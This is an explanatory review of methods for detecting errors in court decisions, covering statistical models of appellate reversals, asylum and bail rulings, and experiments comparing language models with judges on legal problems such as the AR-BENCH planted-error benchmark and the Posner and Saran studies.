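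The data came from the docket sheets of civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Copus and a colleague wrote a program to extract facts such as the subject of the case, who won in the trial court, the trial judge's identity and professional rating, the number of parties, and what sort of lawyer each side had, if any. Copus trained the model on 16,357 cases decided between 1996 and 2010 and tested it on 1,890 cases from 2011 and 2012. The data excluded prisoners' habeas corpus petitions and appeals of government agency decisions, including immigration cases.

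Nothing on this list describes a legal argument. The model's inputs did not even include the standard of review, or whether the trial court decided the case after a trial or earlier. Copus answers that a model needs only facts that tend to accompany legal merit. If certain lawyers rarely bring weak appeals, for example, the lawyer's name is a clue to the case's strength. Copus also cites a 2004 study by Theodore Ruger and colleagues, in which a model using six general facts about each case correctly forecast 75 percent of US Supreme Court outcomes, while legal specialists got 59.1 percent right.

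That is a good argument that the predictions can be accurate, but a flag still shows the reviewer only that the result is unusual for a case of this kind. The reviewer doesn't learn which rule the panel may have misread, and has to look for the mistake from scratch.

### A worked example

For example, a woman without a lawyer might sue a company, lose in the trial court and appeal. The model estimates from the docket data that 12 percent of panels would reverse. If the panel affirms, its decision has a degree of error of 12 percent. If it reverses, the degree of error is 88 percent. An auditor set to flag anything above 70 percent would flag only the reversal.

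The flag means that about 88 out of 100 panels would be expected to affirm in cases that look like this one on the docket sheet. It does not mean that the panel has an 88 percent chance of being wrong. The woman may have found a serious mistake in the trial judge's reading of the statute, and any panel that read her brief would have reversed. In that case, the auditor would have flagged three judges for recognizing a good argument, because the model's prediction is based only on the fact that people without lawyers usually lose.

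If the model's estimate had been 35 percent, the panel's decision would have had a degree of error of either 35 or 65 percent, and the auditor would not have flagged it either way. This was typical in the Ninth Circuit test, where the initial estimates clustered around 30 to 40 percent and ranged from 7 to 61 percent.

The range also affects which kind of mistake the auditor can find. The degree of error for an affirmance in the test could not exceed 61 percent, so every flag above 70 percent would have fallen on a reversal. Copus later refined the estimates by predicting how 1,000 randomly drawn panels would decide each case. This may have lifted a few estimates above 70 percent, but most flags at that level would still have fallen on reversals. With this amount of data, the method is better at flagging suspect reversals than at finding bad trial rulings that panels affirmed. To catch more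 of those bad rulings, a court would have to lower the threshold and accept more flags.

### How well the Ninth Circuit model performed

Copus first checked the model's calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 percent of the cases given a 30 percent chance of reversal are reversed. When the model's estimate rose by one percentage point, the actual reversal rate rose by 1.06 points on average. The ideal is 1, so the calibration was very good.

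A well-calibrated model can still be poor at telling cases apart. If it gives each of 100 appeals a 30 percent chance of reversal and 30 are reversed, its calibration is perfect. But perhaps any panel would have reversed those 30 and none would have reversed the other 70. In that case, the estimate was badly wrong for every appeal, and an auditor relying on it could not have known which decisions to flag.

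The usual measure of how well a model separates reversed cases from affirmed ones is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen reversed case a higher estimated chance of reversal than a randomly chosen affirmed case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and always ranking the reversed case higher gives an AUC of 1. Copus's model had an AUC of about 0.70, so it gave the affirmed case the higher estimate in about three of every ten such pairs.

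Even a model that perfectly measured the degree of error in every case would not reach an AUC of 1, because the result depends partly on which judges hear the appeal. Copus and Ryan Hübert estimated that at least 40 percent of the Ninth Circuit's civil cases between 1995 and 2013 could have come out differently before another panel. An AUC of 0.70 is therefore somewhat better than it looks, but still far too low to justify calling a ruling wrong without reading it.

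One test was whether judges objected to the decisions that the model marked as unusual. Among published decisions with an estimated degree of error above 70 percent, 29 percent had a dissent. Overall, Copus counts 83 dissents in 498 published decisions, or about 17 percent. Decisions with higher estimates were also more likely to receive negative treatment later in the same case and to be criticized in later opinions. Each additional percentage point of estimated error was associated with a 0.3 to 0.4 percentage point increase in the chance of each of these outcomes.

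These results show that the model detects something real, but they don't explain the 71 percent of high-scoring decisions in which no judge on the panel dissented. Copus argues that an auditor would be most useful in these cases, because three judges who share an unusual view will not dissent, and a judge who disagrees may be too busy to write a dissent. Some of these unanimous decisions were probably mistakes and others were probably sound decisions in unusual cases, but the test cannot separate the two groups. Nobody reviewed the decisions for legal errors, so the test gives neither the model's sensitivity nor its precision.

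The test also covered only published decisions. Judges don't often dissent from unpublished decisions or cite them, so the signs Copus looked for rarely appear in them. Yet almost 90 percent of federal appeals court decisions were unpublished in 2017, and judges generally spend less time on them. How well the model finds mistakes in these decisions is unknown.

### Carelessness that looks like consensus

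A model of how a court usually rules cannot detect a prejudice or misreading that the whole court shares. It can also miss errors that judges habitually make through inattention, even if every judge would recognize them on a careful reading.

Appeals by people without lawyers are the most likely example. In many federal circuits, staff attorneys draft the decisions in these cases and judges approve them. Former Seventh Circuit judge Richard Posner has written that judges tend to "rubber stamp" the drafts, and that that court's staff attorneys recommended affirming 83 percent of the time.

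Copus calculates how this could distort the estimates. Suppose that 75 percent of panels would reverse a certain kind of ruling if they read the case properly, but that one in five of those panels affirms out of carelessness. The recorded reversal rate would be only 60 percent. If panels were equally likely to err in either direction, it would be 65 percent. The distortion is moderate in both cases, but one-sided errors push neglected appeals below appeals that judges actually read in the ranking, so the auditor would direct reviewers away from the litigants who most needed them.

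In the Ninth Circuit data, about 10 percent of appeals without lawyers had estimated chances of reversal in the same range as other civil appeals. Where the estimate was above 20 percent, the court reversed 38 percent of the time. Copus points out that nobody knows how many of the affirmances would have been reversals if judges had spent more time on them.

### Asylum rulings that are predictable before the hearing

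Copus treats a surprising decision as a reason for concern. Researchers including the economist Daniel Chen have argued that a decision can also be suspicious because it is too easy to predict. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) tried to forecast the rulings of US immigration judges using only what the court knew on the day it notified the applicant of a first hearing, before the judge had heard the applicant's story.

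The data contained 602,500 asylum records. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, on 80 percent of them and tested it on the rest. They added information in stages:

| Information in the model | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's identity | 71% | 0.74 |
| Judge and applicant's nationality | 76% | 0.82 |
| Judge, nationality and date of the notice to appear | 78% | 0.84 |
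| All information available when the case opened | 82% | 0.88 |

The full model also included the applicant's language, the place of the hearing, whether the applicant had a lawyer, whether the applicant had come forward voluntarily or was fighting deportation, and the judge's background. The paper's abstract gives 80 percent for judge and nationality alone, but its detailed results show 76 percent.

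These percentages are less impressive than they look, because judges granted asylum in only 35 percent of the cases, and predicting a denial every time would have been right 65 percent of the time. Knowing the judge improved on that by 6 percentage points, and knowing both the judge and the nationality improved on it by 11. The AUC is a fairer measure here because a model can't raise it by always predicting the more common result. The AUC for judge and nationality was 0.82, clearly higher than Copus's figure for appeals.

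Nationality can be a fair predictor of the result. If a government is murdering members of a religious minority, most applicants from that minority may have sound claims, and a careful judge will grant nearly all of them. The judge's identity is harder to defend as a predictor because the courts assign cases at random, but asylum judges were already known to disagree. Dunn and colleagues add a comparison of how predictable each judge is.

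Some judges were much more predictable than others, and the most predictable ones held fewer hearing sessions on average before deciding. The researchers suggest that these judges may be making snap judgments or have made up their minds in advance. They add that the less predictable judges are unlikely to be deciding at random, because those judges hold more sessions.

The link has other possible explanations. It is partly arithmetic, because if a judge denies 95 percent of claims, someone who always guesses denial will be right 95 percent of the time, however carefully the judge listens. The researchers acknowledge this, though they find differences in predictability between judges with similar grant rates. Strict judges might need fewer sessions because discouraged applicants give up earlier. The court's database contains little about what applicants said, so a judge might weigh every detail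 of the testimony and still reach results that can be predicted from the applicant's nationality most of the time.

The finding is therefore a reason to look at how certain judges conduct their hearings, but it does not prove that any of them decided too early. It is also little help in assessing individual rulings. If a judge denies nearly every claim from one country, the predictable denials cover both weak claims and strong ones that the judge failed to notice. An auditor would have to read the files to tell them apart. Dunn and colleagues suggest a gentler use, in which judges enter the basic facts of a new case and see how they have tended to decide similar ones.

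The two approaches are compatible because they use different information to predict rulings. If the result can be predicted from the features of the case, whoever decides it, the law is probably settled, but if predicting it requires knowing who the judge is, the result depends on the judge's habits when it should depend on the law.

### Bail and the problem of missing outcomes

Both methods so far compare judges with one another. In bail cases, researchers can instead compare rulings with later events, because the decision depends largely on predicting whether the defendant will return to court.

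A judge can apply the law correctly and still be wrong about whether a defendant will return to court. One missed court date therefore does not show that the judge made a legal error, so researchers look for patterns, such as a judge who regularly releases high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

The main obstacle is selective labels: researchers can see the outcome only for the defendants whom judges released.

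| Judge's decision | What the defendant does or would have done | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Returns to court | A successful release |
| Release | Misses court | An unsuccessful release |
| Jail | Would have returned | Nothing |
| Jail | Would have missed court | Nothing |

Court records don't show whether jailed defendants would have returned if released, so mistaken decisions to jail are invisible. The jailed defendants also aren't a random sample. For example, a judge might jail young defendants who seem agitated at the hearing and release those who seem calm, nearly all of whom return. If the database records age but not agitation, a model trained on the released defendants would predict that young people are safe to release. An auditing system built on that model would flag the judge for jailing the agitated defendants, even if the judge was right about every one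 of them.

### How accurate risk predictions are

An auditor that judges bail decisions by predicted risk can be only as good as its predictions. Courts already use many risk scores, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) summarizes research on how well they work. One review of six pretrial tools found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Another, of nine sentencing tools, found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people, and a wider range in smaller studies. These tools therefore separate people about as well as Copus's model separates appeals.

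Most of the tools simply add up points for facts such as age and criminal record. More advanced machine learning has not clearly done better, possibly because the records contain too few facts about each person for a complex method to find much more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also complain that few studies report calibration and that many pay too little attention to how the outcome data were produced.

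In the right conditions, ordinary people can predict reoffending nearly as well as some tools. In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. The same paper repeated the experiment with similar results, but found that algorithms pulled ahead when participants weren't told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, and they have to pick out the relevant facts from a hearing, which is harder than reading a tidy summary.

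### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

The best-known comparison between judges and an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018. They trained a gradient boosting model on bail cases from New York City and used differences between judges to address the selective labels problem.

Some judges release more defendants than others, and New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge therefore releases many people whom a stricter judge would have jailed, and researchers can see what those people did after their release. The method has four steps, shown below with invented numbers.

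1. A lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court.
2. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and picks the ten riskiest.
3. The researchers pretend that the judge had jailed those ten. They know what all ten really did, because the judge released them. Say that six missed court.
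4. That leaves 80 released defendants and 12 missed court dates. The strict judge also released 80 but had 15 missed court dates, so the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did.

The comparison does not require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. However, it can show only what would happen if a lenient judge became stricter with an algorithm's help, not what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail.

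Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which the algorithm makes all the release decisions. Compared with the judges, it could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court. For this simulation, the researchers had to estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records. The figures are best read as the potential gain if those estimates hold and everyone follows the algorithm, which is not how courts use such tools.

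### What judges know and what they want

A gap between a judge's decisions and an algorithm's does not prove that the judge was mistaken, because the judge may have had better information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo, neither of which would normally be in the data. A judge who jails a defendant with a clean record after noticing the tattoo would look irrational to an auditor that had only the data.

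But a hearing also contains a lot of misleading information. Judges may read too much into a defendant's manner, and they may also be tired. The extra information from the hearing could therefore make their forecasts better or worse than an algorithm's, and only outcomes can show which. In the New York simulation, the algorithm did better overall without seeing any defendant, which suggests that what judges saw in court did not help them enough to make up for their mistakes in using the written record.

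Judges may also be pursuing aims that the algorithm ignores. One judge might release a single mother who has missed court before, because jail would put her children into care. Another might jail a man who would certainly return for trial but has threatened his wife. Each decision looks like a bad forecast if the auditor counts only missed court dates. New York law at the time required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return, so the second judge was arguably breaking the law, but that is a different criticism from saying that the judge is bad at predicting.

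This problem is more serious in sentencing and parole, where judges may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence. An auditor that scored sentences by reoffending alone would ignore the law's other goals.

### A test for mistaken predictions

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) examines when researchers can rule out these innocent explanations. Its test assumes that a judge may hold any opinion about how bad jail is compared with a missed court date, and may have seen any amount of useful information in the courtroom. It then checks whether any combination of opinions and private information could explain the judge's decisions. If none could, Rambachan concludes that the judge is making "systematic prediction mistakes", meaning that the judge's beliefs about risk do not match the facts in the record.

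Without further assumptions, the test can never flag a judge. Any pattern of decisions could reflect the judge's values if the judge may care directly about every characteristic of a defendant, or very accurate private information if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way. Rambachan therefore adds two restrictions. Some characteristics, such as the number of court dates missed in the past, may influence the judge only as evidence of risk. The behavior of jailed defendants must also be consistent with what happened when other judges released similar people.

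In an invented example of the test, two judges each receive 100 defendants of the same race with clean records. Judge A releases 80, and 8 of them miss court. Judge B releases 95, and 9 miss court. Even if all five defendants whom Judge B jailed would have missed court, the total would be 14. Because the courts assign cases at random, Judge A's 100 defendants should also include at most about 14 who would miss court if released. Eight of those were released, so at most about 6 of the 20 whom Judge A jailed, or 30 percent, would have missed court.

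Judge A also released some defendants of the same race who had often missed court before, and 45 percent of those released failed to return. So Judge A released people with a 45 percent risk while jailing people whose risk was at most 30 percent. Judge A could have jailed just as many people and had fewer missed court dates by jailing some of the higher-risk group and releasing some of the lower-risk group.

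Judge A's values cannot explain jailing safer people while releasing riskier ones. A judge who hates jailing people would release more defendants from both groups, and one who worries about missed court dates would jail more from both. Private information cannot explain the pattern either. If Judge A could spot the reliable people among those with bad records, fewer of the ones Judge A released should have failed to return.

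Rambachan applied the test to individual New York City judges, using decisions from 2008 to 2013, and found that at least 20 percent of them made systematic prediction mistakes. This work began at the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which used the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues (University of Chicago Crime Lab, 2024). The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published Rambachan's article in 2024, and Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported that the published version kept the 20 percent estimate.

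The figure is a minimum, because a judge who passes the test may still be making mistakes that some unusual set of values or private information could in theory excuse. It is also stronger evidence about judges than the earlier comparison. As Rambachan explains, Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges together, so their conclusions about judges' mistakes depend on assuming that all judges have the same values and equally good private information. Rambachan examines each judge separately and needs neither assumption.

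The test's weak point is its restriction on what judges may care about. Rambachan tried several versions of this restriction, including one that allows judges to treat defendants differently because of race. But suppose a judge releases a man with a bad record because he is the only carer for a disabled parent. If carers are common among defendants with bad records, the judge's compassion could look like a failure to understand risk. A judge who fails the test either misjudges risk or cares about something the researcher has ruled out.

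The judges who failed the test reacted too little to differences in risk, treating the most dangerous and the safest defendants more alike than the record justified. Their clearest mistakes concerned defendants at these two extremes, where the written record is most informative.

Rambachan simulated replacing the judges with an algorithm, scoring each policy by a weighted average of missed court dates and jailing and assuming the worst about anything unknown. When the algorithm took over only the extreme cases in which judges were making mistakes, the results were as good as the judges' or up to 20 percent better. When it took over all the cases, the results depended on the relative weight of missed court dates and jailing, and for some weights they were up to 25 percent worse. This is probably because the record contains little information about defendants in less extreme cases, so the judge's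 impressions are more useful there.

An auditor for bail decisions would therefore do best to flag only defendants whom the judge jailed despite a very low predicted risk or released despite a very high one. Someone would still need to find out in each case whether the judge had a good reason that the data did not record.

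## How well language models find legal errors

A statistical auditor can mark a ruling as unusual, but a person then has to find the mistake. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, processes the text of the ruling, so it can identify the rule the judge misapplied. Researchers have tested this ability mainly by planting errors in judgments and giving judges and models the same case to decide.

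### Planted errors in Chinese judgments

AR-BENCH, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published in January 2026, is the most direct test. Its 8,700 criminal judgments come from China's official online database, and each has a single defendant. A prosecutor explained the common kinds of judicial mistake to three graduate students, who then altered many of the judgments to create six kinds of error:

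| Planted error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong charge | Contract fraud becomes ordinary fraud |
| Missing charge | A drunk taxi driver became violent at a police blood test; the altered judgment keeps the conviction for dangerous driving but drops the one for obstructing officials |
| Prison term outside the legal range | One year for issuing false invoices becomes six years and two months |
| Prison term that ignores mitigating or aggravating facts | Six months for a money launderer who surrendered voluntarily becomes four years and seven months |
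| Fine outside a fixed range | 50,000 yuan for selling fake invoices becomes 9,077 yuan |
| Fine outside a range based on the sum involved | 160,000 yuan for a bank employee who gained 80,000 yuan from illegal lending becomes 432,171 yuan, more than five times the gain |

The benchmark has three tasks. In detection, the model receives the facts, the court's reasoning and the judgment, and must say whether the judgment contains an error. In classification, it must say whether the error is in the charge, the prison term or the fine. In correction, the model is told the kind of error and must give the right charge, term or fine.

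Of the 14 models in the test, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 92.0 percent of the detection questions right, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 86.4 percent. Both did slightly better on classification but much worse on correction, where Qwen3-Max got 74.1 percent and GPT-5.1 got 50.9 percent, less than the 61.9 percent of OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Newer models have since superseded all three.

The models were weakest on fines that the law sets as a percentage or multiple of the sum involved. To check such a fine, a model has to find the right sum in the facts, multiply it by the statute's lower and upper limits, and compare the results with the fine. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to poor handling of numbers. In the correction task, models were good at replacing a wrong charge but did poorly at adding one that the judgment had left out.

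When the researchers gave Qwen3-Max the text of the articles of law that a flawed judgment cited, its detection accuracy fell from 94.6 to 92.8 percent. Two models built for Chinese law, Farui-Plus and LawLLM-7B, had detection scores of 48.1 and 26.3 percent, far below those of the general models.

### Accuracy when most judgments are wrong

An accuracy of 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the judgments in the benchmark contain an error. The published scores are consistent with about 80 percent of them containing one, so a program that always answered "error" would score about 80 percent. Five of the 14 models scored lower than that.

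Sensitivity and specificity are more informative. The paper does not report them, but its published averages are enough to work them out approximately:

| Model | Detection accuracy | Sensitivity (wrong judgments flagged) | Specificity (correct judgments left alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3% | 98% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0% | 94% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 87.5% | 87% | 91% |
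| GPT-5.1 | 86.4% | 87% | 84% |
| Always answering "error" | 80% | 100% | 0% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the highest accuracy in the benchmark but wrongly flags nearly three in ten correct judgments. DeepSeek's model is less accurate overall but wrongly flags less than a third as many. A court would probably prefer DeepSeek's model, since correct rulings should greatly outnumber wrong ones in ordinary court work.

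In practice, an AI auditor has to notice an error, identify it and suggest a correction, without anyone telling it that an error exists, so the three scores have to be combined. If success at each step were independent of the others, Qwen3-Max would complete all three steps for about two-thirds of the planted errors, and GPT-5.1 for about 40 percent.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the alterations leave traces. To create a missing charge, the students replaced part of the judgment with text from another defendant's case. In the taxi driver's case, the altered judgment mentions a revoked probation that does not appear in the facts. Where the students deleted mitigating facts, some sentences no longer make sense. The altered fines of 9,077 and 432,171 yuan stand out because the original fines were round numbers. A model could detect any of these traces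 without understanding the law, whereas a judge who misreads a statute usually writes a coherent judgment that is consistent with the mistake.

The benchmark also treats every unaltered judgment as correct. Some of these judgments presumably contain real errors, and a model that found one would lose a point. Corrections are also scored as if the original judgment were right, because they are compared with the sentence the original judge chose, and another judge might lawfully have chosen a different one.

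Li and colleagues compared Qwen3-Max with human annotators on a random sample of 150 cases and concluded that people did substantially better. People were clearly better at correcting errors, scoring 70.1 to the model's 53.8. On detection, both almost certainly did better than guessing, although people scored only 49.5 and the model 48.5. The measure, macro-F1, averages a score for erroneous judgments with a score for correct ones, so nobody could score more than 50 if the sample contained only erroneous judgments. The results fit such a sample if people found about 147 of the 150 errors and Qwen3-Max about 141. The comparison therefore shows that both are good at spotting planted errors, but not how often either would object to a correct judgment.

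### The same appeal before judges and models

Experiments with real judges avoid the problem of artificial errors because the judges make the errors themselves. In 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges each had up to an hour to decide a simulated appeal. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to language models.

The case came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supplied forces that committed atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes.

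Spamann and Klöhn independently varied the precedent and the defendant's character, producing four versions of the case. Some judges received an earlier decision holding that the prosecution did not need this proof, which favored upholding the conviction. The others received a decision that required the proof, which favored overturning the conviction. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had joined a reconciliation commission after the war or one who had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His character was legally irrelevant, so a judge who followed the law should have responded only to the precedent.

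Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began, 25 times on each version. These are the approximate shares that upheld the conviction:

| Version of the case | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent favors upholding, sympathetic defendant | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Precedent favors upholding, unsympathetic defendant | 100% | 92% | 96% |
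| Precedent favors overturning, sympathetic defendant | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Precedent favors overturning, unsympathetic defendant | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges were more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. They upheld his conviction more often when the precedent supported overturning it, but with only about eight judges per version, a few unusual votes could have produced that result.

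The students and GPT-4o responded to the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference to either. Posner and Saran call this formalism, which means following the stated legal rule even when the result seems unjust. They call the judges "realists", after legal realism, which holds that judges are also influenced by morality, policy and personal preference.

GPT-4o was not a very strict formalist, though. When the precedent favored overturning the conviction, GPT-4o still upheld it in about three-quarters of runs. Overall, its decision matched the precedent in about 61% of runs. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so departing from them was not necessarily a legal error. The full documents were also too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, which left out some details that might have mattered.

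Posner and Saran ran the experiment again with other models and settings. In 12 of 14 replications, the models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1, which at one setting tended to decide against the precedent. Meta's Llama 4 Scout responded to the defendant's character as well as to the precedent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest models in the study, responded only to the precedent.

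They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges. In one attempt they told it that sympathy influences real judges, and in another they told it to adopt legal realism. Neither worked. In the realist version, GPT-4o used arguments about policy and justice to defend the result that the precedent already supported.

In another attempt, which is more relevant to auditing, they told GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court's decision was correct. Its answers then followed the precedent more closely, but they also began to vary with the defendant's character, an irrelevant detail. According to the paper, GPT-4o was more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of the judges' tendency. The auditor's role seems to have caused both changes. A newer model might show neither, but a court should test a model in the role it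 will have.

Three of the 31 judges voted to overturn the conviction, but their written explanations gave reasons for upholding it. An auditor could catch this mistake without taking any view of the law. Posner and Saran found no such contradiction in GPT-4o's 100 decisions. A judge with more than an hour and a clerk to read the draft would probably notice the mistake.

### A rule, a standard and a car accident

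A war crimes appeal is unlike most judges' daily work. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) therefore repeated a car accident experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 US federal judges in 2017 and 2018.

Two friends who live in the same state have an accident in another. The passenger is severely injured and sues the driver, and the court values the pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. One state is Kansas, which in the experiment's materials limits such damages to $250,000, and the other is Nebraska, which has no limit. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

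The answer depends on where the passenger sues. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota courts use a flexible standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived at the time. They made eight versions of the case by varying the court, the location of the accident and which of the two people was more sympathetic. The judges had 50 minutes, with arguments from both sides and the full text of every source cited.

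By Klerman and Spamann's standard, 52 percent of the judges followed the law. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 of its runs. Other models varied widely:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 got exactly half the cases right because it always chose the state where the friends lived, which is the expected answer in South Dakota but the wrong one in Wyoming. Newer models have since replaced even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which date from 2025, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

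GPT-5's perfect score on one problem does not show that it never makes legal errors. The model received all the relevant law and a settled account of the facts, so it did not have to find a missing precedent or decide whether a witness was lying. Posner and Saran acknowledge that running one model 200 times is more like asking the same person repeatedly than like asking 200 judges. To check whether GPT-5 had seen the answers during training, they asked it where the materials came from. It could not identify the experiment and several times credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

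GPT-4o scored 90 percent, but its mistakes overlapped with the judges'. All 21 of its wrong answers came from the South Dakota cases in which the friends lived in Kansas, and most of the judges got those cases wrong too. In 12 of those answers, GPT-4o treated the driver's move away after the accident as meaning that the friends had no shared home state. Of the 17 judges who gave the wrong answer, 9 made the same mistake. An auditor that makes the same mistakes as the judges will approve many of the rulings that most need flagging.

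Some of GPT-4o's other wrong answers relied on a Hawaii case that one side had cited but that did not really fit, which suggests that a party's arguments can mislead a model.

### Error or judgment?

An auditor based on GPT-5 would have flagged 29 of the 61 judges. Whether those flags would have been right depends largely on how much freedom South Dakota's standard gives a judge.

Only three of the 29 departures came from Wyoming, which has a fixed rule. The other 26 came from South Dakota, where 48 of the judges "sat". Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law requires a court to choose the state where both people lived. Under its standard, the court must consider several connections, including the place of the injury and the place where the relationship was centered. One judge who chose Kansas noted that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, and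 found the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. Other judges may disagree with that reasoning, but it's hard to call it lawless.

If South Dakota law allows either answer, only three of the 61 judges reached a result the law did not permit, and two of those three invoked a public policy exception to Wyoming's rule. The judges' apparent error rate would then fall from 48 percent to about 5 percent or less.

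A judge can still make a legal error in reaching a result that a flexible standard permits. Fourteen of the 26 judges who departed from the expected result in South Dakota made the mistake about the driver's move. The legal test depends on where people lived when the accident happened, so these judges misapplied it, even if a sound argument could have led to the same result. An auditor would have been right to flag those 14 decisions, though a higher court might have found the error harmless. An auditor that only compared outcomes could not have distinguished these judges from the one who carefully weighed the connections with Kansas.

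It is harder to evaluate a judge who knows the rule but departs from it because the result seems unfair. In the war crimes case, the judges seem to have departed from precedent for a sympathetic defendant. In the car accident case, sympathy for either party had no significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges instead disliked the limit on damages. The judges applied the limit in 31 percent of cases, although the expected answers called for it in 46 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but their explanation is plausible because 14 state supreme courts have struck down such limits.

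A strict formalist considers such departures errors, because the legislature chose to limit damages and a judge who avoids the limit overrides that choice. People in the same legal position also get different results depending on which judge hears their case and whether that judge likes them.

Legal realists reply that lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so a legal system needs judges who will sometimes soften a rule. In their view, this apparent weakness prevents absurd results and helps the public accept the law. A perfectly consistent machine might then do harm by putting pressure on judges to apply rules where they have learned from experience not to.

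In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran lean toward the realists, partly because the law students also followed precedent. They argue that if GPT-4o is a better judge than the professionals because it follows precedent, then the students must be better judges too, which few people would accept. The argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be better than judges at applying a precedent to a written file and still be much worse at running a trial or assessing a witness. Experience might make judges wiser, but it might also teach them that they can get away with following their own preferences.

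None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their reasons. That seems to me the strongest argument against treating their departures as legitimate judgment. If a judge openly argues that a rule would cause an injustice, the losing side can answer the argument and a higher court can review it. Neither can do so when the judge favors a defendant without saying so. Such omissions also affect the models, which learn from published opinions. Because these opinions seldom record what besides the law influenced the judges, Posner and Saran suspect that the models have absorbed an "official story" in which judges only apply the law.

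This suggests how an auditor should handle departures from a rule, though it does not settle when a judge may make one. If the law gives the judge a choice, a departure from the usual result is not an error. If the rule is fixed and the judge has given a reason for an exception, the auditor should assess that reason. An unexplained departure is the best candidate for a flag.

### Answers that change from one run to the next

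Even someone who prefers strict rule-following needs a model that gives the same answer each time. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said of very close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." But human judges are not allowed to decide cases by flipping coins. The Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, who had settled a child custody dispute that way.

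Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tell Shull's story in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* because they found something similar in language models. They had OpenAI's o1 model write short summaries of 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, changing the names and including the best arguments for each side. They then asked three models which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times with the "temperature", which controls how random the output is, set to zero.

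Claude 3.5 still gave both answers at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. The researchers also tested o1, whose temperature could not be lowered, on 50 of the questions, and its answers changed on 14. Tiny differences in how the companies' servers order and round their calculations may explain the changes, but outsiders can't check because the models are proprietary.

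A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently on different runs. For example, it found in some runs that a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and in others that it did not. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect that the model might argue the other side just as persuasively on the next run.

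These questions were unusually hard, and newer models have long since replaced all four models. GPT-5's perfect consistency in the car accident experiment is compatible with the result, because the materials in that experiment fairly clearly supported one answer, and a model that is consistent on easy cases may not be consistent on close ones.

One remedy would be to run an auditor many times and flag a ruling only if nearly all the runs reject it. The data give little support for treating mixed answers as evidence that the law itself is unsettled, because most of the instability came from the particular model rather than from the difficulty of the question. Only 24 of the 500 questions produced unstable answers from all three main models, and the correlations between the models' stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18.

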